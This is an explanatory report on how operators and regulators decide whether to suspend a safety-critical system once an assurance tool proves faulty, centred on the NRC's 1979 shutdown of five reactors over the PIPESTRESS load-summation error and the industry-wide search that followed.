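# Suspending a deployed safety-critical system after its assurance tools prove faulty

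## Safety cases, the tools behind them, and how the tools fail

A safety-critical system is one whose failure could kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include nuclear reactors, airliners and, more recently, driverless cars and some uses of AI models. The operator has to argue that the system is safe before running it, rather than run it and wait for a disaster. A regulator, or the operator's own management if there is none, decides whether the argument is good enough. Much of the evidence comes from tools: computer programs, test methods and models that predict or check how the system will behave.

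Sometimes people find a fault in one of these tools after the system has gone into service. In 1979, an error in a computer code led to the shutdown of five US reactors. Such a fault weakens the argument for safety but does not by itself show that the system is dangerous. The operator and the regulator must then decide whether to suspend the system (halt it until stated conditions are met), restrict its use, or let it run while engineers repeat the analysis.

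### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A case for a ferry on a sheltered lake does not show that the same ferry is safe at sea. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965, and lists cars, healthcare, high-rise buildings and AI among the fields that have since adopted them. Engineers are supposed to maintain the case from early design until the system is scrapped, so a discovery in the tenth year of operation still bears on it.

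Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and evidence at the leaves. One of their examples concerns software whose reliability engineers want to establish by random testing, as some nuclear safety cases do. Filled out slightly, it looks like this:

| Part | In the example |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The software fails rarely enough for its job. |
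| Argument | A sound test process reveals how often the software fails. The process is sound if the pass/fail judgements are right, the procedure is right, the software on test is the software that will run, and nothing else could spoil the result. |
| Evidence | The record of test runs, each with a pass or a fail. |
| Tool | The test oracle, meaning whatever decides if each outcome was correct. |

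The oracle never goes into the plant. But if it judges badly, the record of passes is worth very little, however long it is.

An assurance tool is any software, test method or model whose output serves as evidence of safety but which is not part of the system itself. Stress and simulation codes calculate loads that engineers would not want to create in a real system, such as the load on a reactor pipe in an earthquake. Engineers compare that load with the one at which the pipe would fail, and the difference is the safety margin. Test rigs apply the load to a real specimen instead. Statistical models estimate a failure rate from a limited record of operation. Formal verifiers search for a mathematical proof that a program has some property for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs tried.

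The main tools for AI models are evaluations, in which developers set a model tasks or have people try to make it misbehave, then infer from the results what it can and will do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists these tests alongside benchmark comparisons, expert judgement, records from real use and studies of a model's internal workings. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for advanced AI tend to argue that a model is safe because its developer found nothing wrong at deployment. An aircraft engine's safety case is based on design decisions made over years, with testing as one step among many. If they are right, a faulty test weakens an AI developer's case more than an engine maker's, because the AI developer's case has less other support.

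### Four ways a tool fails

The direction of a tool's error matters as much as its size to anyone deciding whether to suspend a system in service. A non-conservative error makes the system look safer than it is, while a conservative error makes it look more dangerous, which wastes money but does not make people less safe.

A tool may use a wrong method or contain a coding mistake. Such errors can go in either direction, since a wrong sign can raise a calculated load as easily as lower it. But the ones that survive years of use are probably more often non-conservative, because engineers have good reason to recheck a result that fails a sound pipe and little reason to recheck one that passes a weak pipe.

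A tool may also be correct within the range where someone validated it and unreliable outside. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that engineers validated their test oracle thoroughly, but on the previous version of the system, and that the requirements have since changed a little. To see what the old validation is worth, they use a measure that compares how probable the evidence e would be if the claim c were true with how probable it would be if c were false:

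(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Suppose a sound oracle would pass the validation 95% of the time and an unsound one 5% of the time. The measure is then 0.9, which is strong support. But an oracle that misjudges only the new requirements would also pass the old validation 95% of the time, so the measure is zero. Using an oracle outside its validated range therefore has no typical direction of error, because the old validation provides no information about the part that changed.

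Even a perfect tool can give wrong results if its inputs are wrong. Honest mistakes, such as an out-of-date drawing of the pipework, can make a system look either safer or less safe than it is, but falsified inputs nearly always make it look safer, because people falsify data in order to pass. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for recording doubts about safety cases, similarly warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence scores to give an illusion of rigour. Running a second, independent program will not reveal input errors if it uses the same wrong data as the first.

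When a checker passes what it should reject, the product itself does not change. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics and software, puts such tools in class T2, which includes test generators and programs that scan code for defects. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023), a guide for assessors, defines a T2 tool as one whose errors can fail to reveal a defect but cannot directly create one in the software. A compiler falls outside the definition of an assurance tool because its output becomes part of the running system, where its errors can introduce defects.

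### Undercutting and rebutting evidence

Learning that a tool is faulty provides what philosophers call undercutting evidence, which removes the support for a claim without showing the claim to be false. Rebutting evidence, by contrast, is evidence that a claim is false. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* illustrates both with swans. Someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells her that they are not, which is rebutting evidence. Then Simon, whom she trusts, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark undercuts Herbert's claim, but Herbert may still be right by accident.

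A stress code can take Herbert's place in the example. Its output is the reason for believing that a pipe would survive an earthquake, until an engineer finds an error in the code. The pipe may still survive. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise class the oracle validated on an old version as undercutting, because the flaw is in the link between the evidence and the claim. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes a scheme that reserves "undercutting" for faults in reasoning and uses "undermining" for unreliable evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby use "undercutting" for both, and the difference seldom affects a decision about suspension.

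Suppose, for illustration, that engineers relying on general experience would give the pipe an 85% chance of meeting its earthquake limit, and that the stress analysis raises this to 99%. If the analysis proves worthless, the figure returns to 85% rather than falling to 1%. If a reanalysis with a corrected code then finds the pipe overloaded, that is rebutting evidence, and the figure might drop to 10%.

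A tool flaw usually only undercuts the support for a safety claim, but it can also be evidence that the claim is false. Designers often use a code to size a part as well as to check it, trimming material until the calculated load is just within the limit. If the code understates loads, the trimmed parts are probably weaker than experience with similar parts would suggest, so the discovery is some evidence against the safety claim. An engineer who learns of a tool error should therefore find out early whether it is non-conservative and whether the tool shaped the design.

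Even a purely undercutting flaw can greatly weaken a large argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks. The fragment has seven components, which are treated as independent and must all hold. Reaching 95% confidence in the whole requires 99.3% confidence in each component, because the seven confidences are multiplied together. If confidence in one component falls to 50%, confidence in the whole falls to about 48%. That figure measures how well the argument supports its claim, so it does not imply a 52% chance of harm.

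A claim is more secure when separate arguments support it. On Pollock's account, a conclusion stands as long as at least one undefeated argument supports it. A physical test of the pipe could therefore still support the claim after the calculation has failed, provided the test did not rely on the same code. Doubts can also be defeated, and Bloomfield and Rushby expect engineers to answer each one, either by showing on closer analysis that it makes no difference or by changing the system or its safety case.

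An operator therefore faces a different decision when a system is no longer shown safe than when it has been shown unsafe. A system shown unsafe has a known hazard, which the operator has to remove before carrying on. If the system is only no longer shown safe, the operator does not know whether anything is wrong. The most useful next step is to find out, and the hard part is deciding what to do with the system in the meantime. Stopping at every report of a software bug would idle many safe systems. Carrying on as before would make the safety case a formality, because the system would keep its permission to operate even after the reasons for granting it no longer held.

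In European aviation, EASA's *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020) sets out how manufacturers should grade problems that remain unresolved when they seek approval. One of its examples is a requirement that engineers never fully verified because their process broke down. Manufacturers may not give this the low grade meant for procedural lapses, because the effect on safety "remains undetermined". They must give it one of the two highest grades, even though the software may not be defective.

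### Qualifying tools before use

Industries have long known that tools fail. They try to deal with this in advance through tool qualification, in which a tool's user gathers evidence that it is dependable enough for the task before relying on it.

In aviation the main document is DO-330, published in 2011. It sets five levels of rigour, based on how critical the aircraft's software is and what a tool error could do. For the most critical software, a tool whose output becomes part of that software needs level 1, the strictest. A tool that could only fail to detect an error needs level 5. LDRA, a maker of testing tools, places its own test suite at level 5 however critical the software. So the tools that produce safety evidence mostly get the least scrutiny. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215* that aviation rules require several successive checks, so an error that one check misses should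 still go through another. If the user relies on the tool to justify dropping some of those other checks, the requirement for critical software rises to level 4. At level 5 the user needs no information from the toolmaker about how it built the tool, which is reasonable only if the other checks are independent.

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, classifies tools by two judgements, which Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials Ensuring Confidence in Your Software Tools* describes as whether a malfunction could affect safety and how likely someone is to prevent or catch it. Together they determine a confidence level, and tools at the lowest level need no qualification. IEC 61508-3 requires users to work out how T2 and T3 tools might fail (T3 includes compilers) and to take precautions. According to the 61508 Association, these may include checking the output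 or using a second, different tool for the same purpose. Barrett and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers of the most advanced AI models have no comparable standard and must decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

These rules address known flaws mainly when someone is about to rely on the tool. Under DO-330, the user analyses the tool's known problems before claiming credit for its results. For cars, Embitel's *Why is Software Tool Qualification Indispensable in ISO 26262 Based Software Development* lists known malfunctions and the safeguards against them among the information a tool's evaluators need at the start. The FAA circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls for an analysis of what is affected when a qualified tool or its working environment changes. But that circular contains no rule for aircraft already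 in service when a tool used to assure them proves faulty, and the 61508 Association's checklist for support tools has no entry for the equivalent case.

Under EASA's guidance, a problem recorded after approval should go through the same reporting process as earlier ones, and the manufacturer should correct any systemic fault behind it. The guidance sets no deadline for either step and gives no criteria for deciding whether the aircraft may keep flying in the meantime.

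Qualifying a tool leaves records that help when someone later finds a flaw in it. The 61508 Association's checklist requires developers to record each relevant tool's version and the items they used it for, so an operator can look up which items a newly found flaw might affect. Some toolmakers also warn their customers. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools for aviation software, says it sends customers a description of any serious flaw and a workaround if there is one. The customer still has to work out how the flaw affects systems already in service.

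## The 1979 shutdown of five US reactors over a computer code error

On 13 March 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, ordered the owners of five reactors to shut them down, or keep them shut down, because of an error in a computer code. The engineering firm Stone & Webster had used the code to check that safety piping would withstand an earthquake at Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee in Maine, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. The code was not part of any reactor, and no earthquake had damaged one. This makes the episode the closest precedent for suspending a working system over a faulty assurance tool, although by the time the NRC acted it had other concerns about the reactors besides the code error.

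### How the code combined earthquake loads

Nuclear fuel goes on producing heat after a reactor stops, so water has to keep flowing over it. The pipes that supply this water must survive the strongest earthquake assumed in the plant's design.

Stone & Webster calculated the earthquake load on each pipe and support with a code called PIPESTRESS. The code worked out the largest load that horizontal and vertical shaking would each put on a pipe. It then added these loads with their plus and minus signs, so loads in opposite directions cancelled. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979) traces the fault to a subroutine named SHOCK 2.

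Suppose, with invented numbers, that the horizontal shaking puts a load of +10 on a support and the vertical shaking a load of −8.

| Method | Calculation | Combined load |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algebraic sum (PIPESTRESS) | 10 − 8 | 2 |
| Square root of the sum of squares (newer codes) | √(10² + 8²) | 12.8 |
| Absolute sum | 10 + 8 | 18 |

Each load is a peak value, and the horizontal and vertical shaking are not synchronized. When the horizontal load reaches 10, the vertical load may act against it, act with it or be close to zero. The absolute sum covers the worst case, where both loads peak together in the same direction. The square root gives a lower figure because the peaks are unlikely to coincide. PIPESTRESS in effect assumed that the two loads would always peak together in opposite directions, so it would have passed a support that could carry a load of only 5.

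Engineers can legitimately add loads with their signs if they calculate the loads moment by moment through the earthquake, because each sign then shows the load's real direction at that instant. The NRC made this exception in its orders, but PIPESTRESS did not calculate loads this way.

The error understated the loads on some pipes but not on others. Had both loads in the example been positive, PIPESTRESS would have given 18, more than the newer codes give. If horizontal shaking loaded a pipe only horizontally and vertical shaking loaded it only vertically, the loads could not cancel. Engineers therefore could not tell from the flaw alone which pipes were too weak, and had to recalculate each one.

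The error was not a typing mistake either. Another code, ADLPIPE, summed loads in the same way, and its developer, I. W. Dingwell of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, explained why in a memo that the NRC attached to its *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart*. He had written the method for an earthquake that moves the ground along a single slanted line. The horizontal and vertical parts of such a motion rise and fall together, so their signs matter. But a user who entered three independent directions in one run also got the algebraic sum, which could fall as low as zero within one mode (pattern) of vibration. Dingwell believed the total over all modes would still be within about a third of the figure from the sum of squares.

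When engineers designed the five plants, the government had no specific guidance on combining these loads, and firms used all three methods in the table. Guidance in December 1974 called for more conservative methods at later plants, but NRC staff did not check which methods the older plants had used.

The NRC's *Seismic Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979) began a search of other plants, which turned up algebraic summation in several other firms' codes. At the NRC's *Briefing on Seismic Design Capability of Operating Reactors* (1979), Commissioner Gilinsky found it odd that so many expert organisations had made the same error. Larry Shao, an NRC engineer, replied that the whole field was new at the time, and that in ten years current methods might look wrong too.

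### From overweight valves to a faulty code

Finding the cause took more than five months from the first sign of trouble. The chronology that the NRC (1979) sent to Representative John Dingell begins at Beaver Valley, which Duquesne Light operated. Stone & Webster was altering the safety injection system, which pumps water into the reactor if a pipe breaks, and had entered some of its lines into a newer code, NUPIPE. Meanwhile, a supplier reported that check valves in the system were heavier than the design assumed. The manufacturer, Velan, had put the wrong weight on its drawings. This input error was unrelated to how PIPESTRESS added loads.

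While calculating the effect of the extra weight, Stone & Webster found stresses that did not agree with the original analysis. On 2 October 1978 it told the station manager that the original hand calculations contained an error. On 25 October it added that one line would be significantly overstressed, and Duquesne telephoned the NRC's regional office. In its written report two days later, Duquesne also attributed the problem to a hand-calculation method.

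An NRC inspector visited the plant within a week and asked how anyone knew that the error affected only the six points, only the safety injection system and only Beaver Valley. These were the right questions, but the answers were slow to arrive. On 9 November Duquesne withdrew its first report as mistaken, because engineers had since analysed the lines by computer and found them acceptable. The inspector returned in mid-November and found no information on site, then telephoned on 30 November and on 1, 4 and 5 December.

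In its full report, which arrived on 6 December, Duquesne still attributed the overstress to the difference between computer results and the old chart-based hand method, and declared the corrective action complete. It also mentioned that PIPESTRESS and NUPIPE summed forces differently, but defended the PIPESTRESS method as acceptable for a plant of Beaver Valley's age. No one at the NRC understood that this difference in summing was the real cause until three months later.

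The misdescription mattered because it determined where people looked for errors. A hand-calculation error can affect only pipes that were calculated by hand, while a code error can affect any pipe analyzed with the code, at any plant. Duquesne identified 103 lines that might have the supposed hand-calculation problem and reviewed 55 of them. It cleared the other 48 using 1974 results from PIPESTRESS, the faulty code, which it noted were available and acceptable.

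In the week before Christmas, the inspector read Stone & Webster's detailed analysis, questioned the firm's engineers, and persuaded colleagues in the NRC's reactor licensing office that there might be a problem. The NRC itself then lost several weeks. Its regional office sent a memo to headquarters on 18 January 1979, but around 2 February the inspector and the licensing project manager discovered that nobody had formally handed the matter over. On 1 March the NRC asked Stone & Webster for a sample computer run. The firm's policy was not to give out such proprietary data, so it agreed to bring a run to a meeting instead.

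That meeting took place on 8 March, 19 weeks after Duquesne's first telephone call. NRC engineers went into it believing that both codes were sound and that somebody had made a modelling or input error. When they examined the run, they saw that loads were cancelling each other out.

NRC staff later told Senator Hart that their pace had matched the danger as they understood it at the time. That is probably true, but their understanding depended on what the plant's owner and its contractor told them. But the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, wrote to Dingell that the delay had troubled the agency and that inspectors were looking into a possible breach of the rule on reporting defects.

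Once the NRC knew the cause, it acted quickly. On 9 March it told the owners of the other four reactors, and Duquesne took Beaver Valley off power for the weekend to await results. The NRC sent three people to Stone & Webster's Boston offices, and Duquesne sent eight. Stone & Webster used its computer full time for the reanalysis. By 11 March the early results showed problems in the pipes as well as their supports, and on 12 March NRC staff in Boston confirmed stresses above the allowable limits. The NRC issued the shutdown orders the next day.

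### The orders and the reasons for them

The NRC's *Order to Show Cause* for Beaver Valley required the owner to explain why it should not have to reanalyse the piping, make any necessary changes, and keep the plant shut in the meantime. The owner had twenty days to answer and could ask for a hearing. But the order took effect immediately and gave the plant 48 hours to reach cold shutdown, in which the reactor is off and its water is below boiling point. Harold Denton, who directed the NRC's Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, signed all five orders. Surry 2 was already shut down for repairs to its steam generators, so its order only required it to stay shut.

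Denton's main concern was that a single earthquake could both break the circuit that carries cooling water through the reactor and disable the emergency system meant to replace the lost water. Reactors have several layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth, so that one failure does not lead to disaster. This only works if the layers do not fail together. Stone & Webster had used the same code on many safety systems in each plant, so the same mistake could have weakened both the main circuit and its backup.

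By 13 March the NRC also had evidence of actual overstress, at least for Beaver Valley, where the early reanalysis had found several pipes with calculated stresses beyond their limits. In the terms used earlier, the code error undercut the claim that the piping met its limits, and the new calculations rebutted it. The calculations were weaker evidence that the pipes would break, because designers keep stresses well below the real strength of the material, as Denton told Congress on 21 March (testimony attached to Kenneke, 1979, *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions*).

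The NRC had no such results for the other four reactors. Denton (1979) explained in the Surry orders that Stone & Webster had used the same revision of the same code there, so the NRC could expect a similar problem. The NRC accordingly used slightly more cautious wording for Surry, writing that the potential for serious harm in an earthquake "could be" widespread enough to compromise defence in depth, whereas for Beaver Valley it wrote "is".

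The NRC's conduct between 8 and 13 March suggests that it would not have shut the reactors over the code error alone, though this is uncertain. It learned of the error on a Thursday and did not order any plant to stop that day or the next. It asked Duquesne to have its safety committee review the situation, and it drafted several options while waiting for numbers from Boston. Duquesne stopped Beaver Valley voluntarily, and the NRC let the other plants run over the weekend. The 1979 shutdown is an uncertain example of suspension over a tool error alone, because the NRC also acted on a way for the error to defeat several protections at once and on five days of reanalysis that had begun to find real problems.

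The orders contain no estimate of how likely an earthquake was. Five weeks later, on 17 April, a magnitude 4.0 earthquake struck about 10 kilometres from Maine Yankee while the plant was shut. Staff felt it in the control room, but it did no damage and did not trigger the plant's strong-motion recorder.

### Alternatives to a shutdown

Witnesses for Stone & Webster told Congress that the NRC had other safe options. They suggested running the reactors at lower power, setting up an earthquake watch, or adding staff at the plants. Hendrie answered each suggestion in the NRC's June letter to Dingell.

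He wrote that lower power would reduce the energy stored in the reactor core, but the water in the pipes would stay at the same temperature and pressure. The stresses in the pipes would therefore be the same, and so would the chance of an earthquake causing an accident.

Hendrie objected to an earthquake watch, writing that nobody could forecast the time, place or strength of an earthquake accurately enough. He added that even a successful forecast would do little to help the plant withstand the shaking. This second point is debatable, since an operator with a day's warning could have put the reactor into cold shutdown, which is what the NRC ordered anyway. But without forecasts, the operator would have had no warning.

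Extra staff would not be needed to shut the reactor down, because the operators already on duty could do it by hand when the shaking began, and it would shut down automatically if there was damage. Extra staff might help to restore cooling afterwards. Hendrie accepted this, but thought nobody could readily establish how much they would help.

His overall objection was that none of the three proposals would correct the possible weakness in the piping. A shutdown does not strengthen the pipes either, but it puts less stress on them because the water is cooler and at low pressure. It also makes a broken pipe less dangerous, because the fuel gives off much less heat once the reactor has been off for a while. Lower power would have achieved a little of this, and the other proposals almost none.

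### The comparison with Three Mile Island

On 28 March, fifteen days after the orders, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered a partial meltdown. Babcock & Wilcox had made the reactor, and some of the company's other reactors kept running. Senator Hart asked the NRC why it had shut five plants within days over a calculation but left these running after a real accident.

NRC staff replied that they had perceived the risk at the five plants as at least as high as at the Babcock & Wilcox plants, because one earthquake could both cause an accident and disable the protection against it. The accident at Three Mile Island had required several actions in a particular sequence, and staff judged a repeat unlikely within a few weeks. They acknowledged that the Three Mile Island accident had happened, whereas the earthquake was hypothetical.

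They also had ways to lower the risk at the Babcock & Wilcox plants without shutting them down. The NRC issued bulletins that prepared operators for the kind of disturbance that had started the accident, and it required new pressure settings that made relief valves less likely to open. Babcock & Wilcox supplied calculations that it said showed good cooling in several cases where the normal feedwater supply failed. Nobody had found a comparable quick measure for pipes that might be too weak.

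Commissioner Bradford had reserved his final judgement until the staff completed a general review of the Babcock & Wilcox design. The contrast ended after that review, when staff recommendations led to the temporary shutdown of all the other Babcock & Wilcox plants for further changes. The NRC's answer therefore explains a delay of some weeks, but it does not show that the reactors were safe enough to run indefinitely without modification.

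### What the reanalysis found

NRC staff gave Senator Hart results showing that Beaver Valley needed changes to six pipe supports, three additional snubbers and reinforcement of at least one branch connection. (A snubber is a device that lets a pipe move slowly as it heats up but holds it against sudden shaking.) About 95% of the calculated stresses and loads would have stayed within their limits in the plant's design earthquake, which had a ground acceleration of 0.125 g, or one-eighth of gravity. The remaining 5% would have stayed within their limits only in weaker shaking, possibly as weak as 0.05 g. The original analysis had therefore made large errors for some parts of the plant, but no dangerous ones for most of it.

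Many of the faults were unrelated to how the code added loads. Engineers had to compare their drawings with the plant as built for the reanalysis, and the two often did not match. Stone & Webster's *Report on the Reanalysis of Safety-Related Piping Systems* (1979) gives the reasons for changing seven supports on two groups of pipes at Beaver Valley. Four differed from the original design, one was marginal as designed, and only two were overloaded by earthquake forces.

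The results at Surry 1 were similar. According to the NRC's *Order* lifting the plant's suspension, the owner reanalysed 63 piping problems, each a stretch of pipe treated as one calculation. Nineteen needed hardware changes, but only four of these involved supports with too much earthquake stress. The rest came from mismatches with the plant as built, heat stresses and differences in modelling. Inside the containment building, 66 of 487 supports needed changes, only a few of them because the calculated load had risen significantly. At Maine Yankee, the NRC's *Termination of Order to Show Cause* records changes to only two supports, whose base plates were too flexible.

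In June an NRC official told the commissioners that differences between the plants as designed and as built were causing most of the overstress at the plants shut down in March, according to the unofficial transcript of the briefing. Supports were missing or in the wrong place at some plants, including others besides these five. At one plant, the drawings showed a straight run of pipe where the pipe had a bend that shifted it by six feet.

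These counts probably understate the errors in PIPESTRESS's results, because the owners used newer methods and criteria to clear some parts that had failed the first recalculation. Even so, the code error seems to have left few parts too weak. The NRC could not have known this in March, when early results suggested otherwise. Without the reanalysis, it would have taken longer to discover that the plants did not match their drawings, which proved to be the more common fault.

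NRC staff also told Senator Hart that the newly found earthquake design deficiencies raised the probability of a core melt by a factor of three to four over the figure in the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of accident risks that used Surry as its model for one of the two main types of US reactor. The staff did not show their calculations, and the estimate covers the deficiencies in general, so it does not isolate the effect of PIPESTRESS.

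Years before the inspector examined the calculation, the study's independent reviewers had looked at how Surry's designers combined earthquake loads and noted that the method was incorrect. But they mistakenly thought that the code added the loads without their signs, as in the absolute sum of 18 above. They therefore wrongly concluded that the error was conservative, and moved on.

### When the reactors were allowed to restart

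In the month after the orders, the work went more slowly than the NRC had expected. On 12 April Al Kenneke, acting head of its policy office, estimated when each plant might restart if nothing went wrong. The table compares those estimates with the dates the NRC lifted the suspensions, though the plants may have returned to power somewhat later.

| Reactor | Analyses to redo | Best-case restart, estimated in April | Suspension lifted |
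| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maine Yankee | 5 | End of April | 24 May 1979 |
| Beaver Valley 1 | 69 | Mid to late May | August 1979 |
| FitzPatrick | 95 | Late May or early June | 14 August 1979 |
| Surry 1 | 48 | Late May or early June | 22 August 1979 |
| Surry 2 | Included with Surry 1 | None given | Still down for steam generator repairs in October 1979 |

Maine Yankee had far less to redo than the others and restarted first, after ten weeks. The other three took about five months. Kenneke explained that the slow part was checking the work, not running the codes. Stone & Webster's engineers had to review each of more than 200 runs in detail, and the owners reviewed them again before sending them to the NRC. Engineers also put a lot of effort into checking that the input data matched the drawings.

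When a calculation showed too much stress, the owners usually ordered a more refined calculation rather than a stronger support, which may have added to the delay. Kenneke thought they were worried about the price of the hardware, but also that a physical change might count as a modification of the plant, which could require a public hearing before restart and prolong the shutdown.

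## Trace which safety claims depend on the faulty tool

An operator who learns that an assurance tool is faulty first has to find out which safety claims depend on it. The answer largely determines what to do next, since the same flaw can affect nearly every safety system at one plant and a couple of minor lines at another. At Beaver Valley, finding out took months because the owner blamed a hand-calculation method and so looked at the wrong pipes.

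### From the flaw to a ranked list of claims

The search has five steps:

1. Pin down the flaw: which versions of the tool contain it, and which options or inputs trigger it.
2. Find every analysis that ran an affected version in an affected way, including analyses of later modifications and any that took their inputs from a faulty result.
3. List the safety claims that each of these analyses supports.
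4. Look for other support for each claim, and count it only if it does not depend on the same tool.
5. Rank the claims that have lost their support by what would happen if they were false, both singly and in combination.

Suppose, for illustration, that version 2 of a stress code understates earthquake loads whenever the user selects signed addition. A plant's engineers might end up with this list:

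| Analysis | Version and option | Claim | Other support | Priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main cooling circuit | 2, signed | The circuit survives the design earthquake | None | Highest |
| Emergency cooling lines | 2, signed | Water reaches the fuel if the circuit breaks | None | Highest |
| Main steam line | 2, signed | The line survives the design earthquake | Vibration test | Medium, until someone confirms where the test loads came from |
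| Cooling line for waste treatment | 2, signed | The line survives the design earthquake | None | Low, because operators can isolate it |
| Fire-water line | 3 | The line survives the design earthquake | Not needed | None |

The main circuit and the emergency lines share the highest priority because one earthquake could break both. An engineer who ranked them separately might judge the failure of either one tolerable, because the other seems to be a backup. The vibration test supports the safety claim for the steam line only if the test engineers did not take their loads from the faulty code. Duquesne Light overlooked this kind of dependence when it used PIPESTRESS results to clear lines at Beaver Valley.

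### How Bulletin 79-07 searched the industry

When the NRC ordered the five plants to shut down in March 1979, its staff believed the error was limited to those plants. They then learned that Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, had also used a code that added loads with their signs. On 14 April the NRC sent Bulletin 79-07 to everyone with a licence to run a power reactor or a permit to build one. Owners of operating plants had 10 days to reply, and owners of unfinished plants had 45.

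In the bulletin, the NRC described the faulty method instead of naming a faulty code, so an owner who had never heard of PIPESTRESS could still recognise the problem. The NRC listed the ways a code might wrongly add peak loads with their signs, across directions of shaking or modes of vibration, and asked owners whether anyone had used them on the plant's safety piping. Any owner who found one of these methods had to list the affected systems and send the relevant parts of the program so that NRC engineers could read the code. All owners had to explain how they had checked their piping codes.

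Owners who found the error also had to submit a plan for reanalysis and estimate how much the error reduced the plant's ability to withstand an earthquake until that work was done. Other regulators would do well to ask for the same estimate, because they can't judge from a list of affected pipes whether the plant can run while engineers reanalyze them.

By late June the search had identified 25 operating reactors, five times as many as the NRC had known about in March. Parameter, Inc.'s *Closeout of IE Bulletin 79-07* later reviewed the owners' replies, found enough evidence to close the matter at 111 of 124 facilities, and proposed follow-up at the other 13.

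An input error calls for a different search. To trace the overweight check valves found at Beaver Valley, the NRC asked plants about the valve rather than about any code. At the June NRC briefing, staff told the commissioners that 48 of the 65 plants that had answered so far used the valves. The necessary changes were small, and only one pipe hanger was found to be overstressed.

### Which plants stopped, and why

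In October 1979 the NRC gave Senator Hart a plant-by-plant list. It shows extensive use of the faulty summation at eight of the 25 reactors, and use on a few lines or systems at the other 17. The staff took "extensive" to mean that the summation affected essentially all of a reactor's safety-related systems.

| What happened | Extensive use | Limited use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NRC ordered a shutdown | Beaver Valley 1, FitzPatrick, Surry 1 and 2 | Maine Yankee |
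| Owner shut down voluntarily | Brunswick 1 and 2 | None |
| NRC used an "immediate action letter" | Salem 1 | None |
| Owner shut down over faults found during the review | None | Pilgrim 1 |
| No shutdown over the error | Indian Point 3 | 15 reactors |

How extensively each plant used the tool explains most of this pattern, especially if Maine Yankee counts as an extensive user, as the NRC believed in March. Counting it, eight of the nine extensive users shut down. Of the 16 others, only Pilgrim did. Its owner found snubbers that did not match the design, and the plant's operating rules required a shutdown in that condition.

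Maine Yankee turned out to have only 19 affected lines. If the NRC had known this in March, it might have treated the plant like Indian Point 2, which had 10 affected lines and kept running.

The extent of the error did not show how serious its consequences could be, though. At seven reactors (Cook 1 and 2, Robinson 2, Turkey Point 3 and 4, and Zion 1 and 2) the error affected the main cooling circuit, where a break would be very serious, yet none of them shut down. Judging from the list, I think the error mostly did not affect their emergency cooling systems, so the combination that had worried Denton was missing. At Point Beach the affected lines served only the radioactive waste system and operators could isolate them, and the NRC gave that review low priority.

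Indian Point 3 is the exception. Staff let it keep running, and let the two Brunswick reactors restart, before the owners had finished the reanalysis. The staff had looked at how each plant's code used the faulty method and at conservative assumptions elsewhere in the analysis, and had estimated the corrected stresses from the old results. So the claims about these plants still had some support despite the error.

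Whether a plant was running probably mattered too. The NRC required owners to justify restarting a plant that was shut down or shutting down, but it let Indian Point 3 run during the review. That is hard to defend on risk alone, because the chance of an earthquake was the same. Commissioner Gilinsky asked whether the NRC was applying a consistent standard to all the plants. Staff replied that the technical standard was the same, and that the other owners had agreed to the necessary work without an order.

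### A defect that needed four conditions at once

In December 1979 a defect came to light in NUPIPE, the newer code whose results had helped to expose the error in PIPESTRESS. The NRC's *Computer Code Defect in Stress Analysis of Piping Elbow* (1979) explains that when an engineer modelled a flexible joint at the end of a pipe elbow, the code could swap twisting and bending as it converted loads from the joint's axes to the elbow's. Engineers multiply each of these by a different factor to account for how an elbow concentrates stress, so the swap could make the calculated stress too high or too low.

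The error occurred only when an analysis used the 1967 edition of the piping standard, included an elbow connected to a flexible joint, took the absolute sum of two load cases, and had axes that did not line up. The NRC warned plant owners but did not yet ask them to do anything.

The NRC did ask Stone & Webster to check its own work. The firm's chief licensing engineer replied on 11 January, 25 days after the NRC learned of the defect, that staff had searched the NUPIPE input files by eye and by keyword (Jacobs, 1980). The search covered 19 reactors, including the five from March, and found no case that met the conditions. PIPESTRESS results could not have been checked so quickly, because only recalculation could show which pipes were too weak. But Stone & Webster's answer covered only its own projects, and the NRC knew of other possible users.

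### The SASSI code and the US weapons sites

SASSI, the System for Analysis of Soil-Structure Interaction, calculates how a building and the ground beneath it move together in an earthquake. Engineers use the results to decide how much shaking the building and the equipment inside it must withstand. The University of California at Berkeley developed the code in 1981.

To model a building set into the ground, SASSI has to account for the soil the builders dug out. The original "direct" method links this block of soil to the surrounding ground at every point in the model. A faster "subtraction" method, introduced in 1998, links them only at the block's outer boundary. The user manual came to recommend the faster method, and the Department of Energy (2011) found that almost all of its SASSI calculations for embedded structures in the previous ten years had used it.

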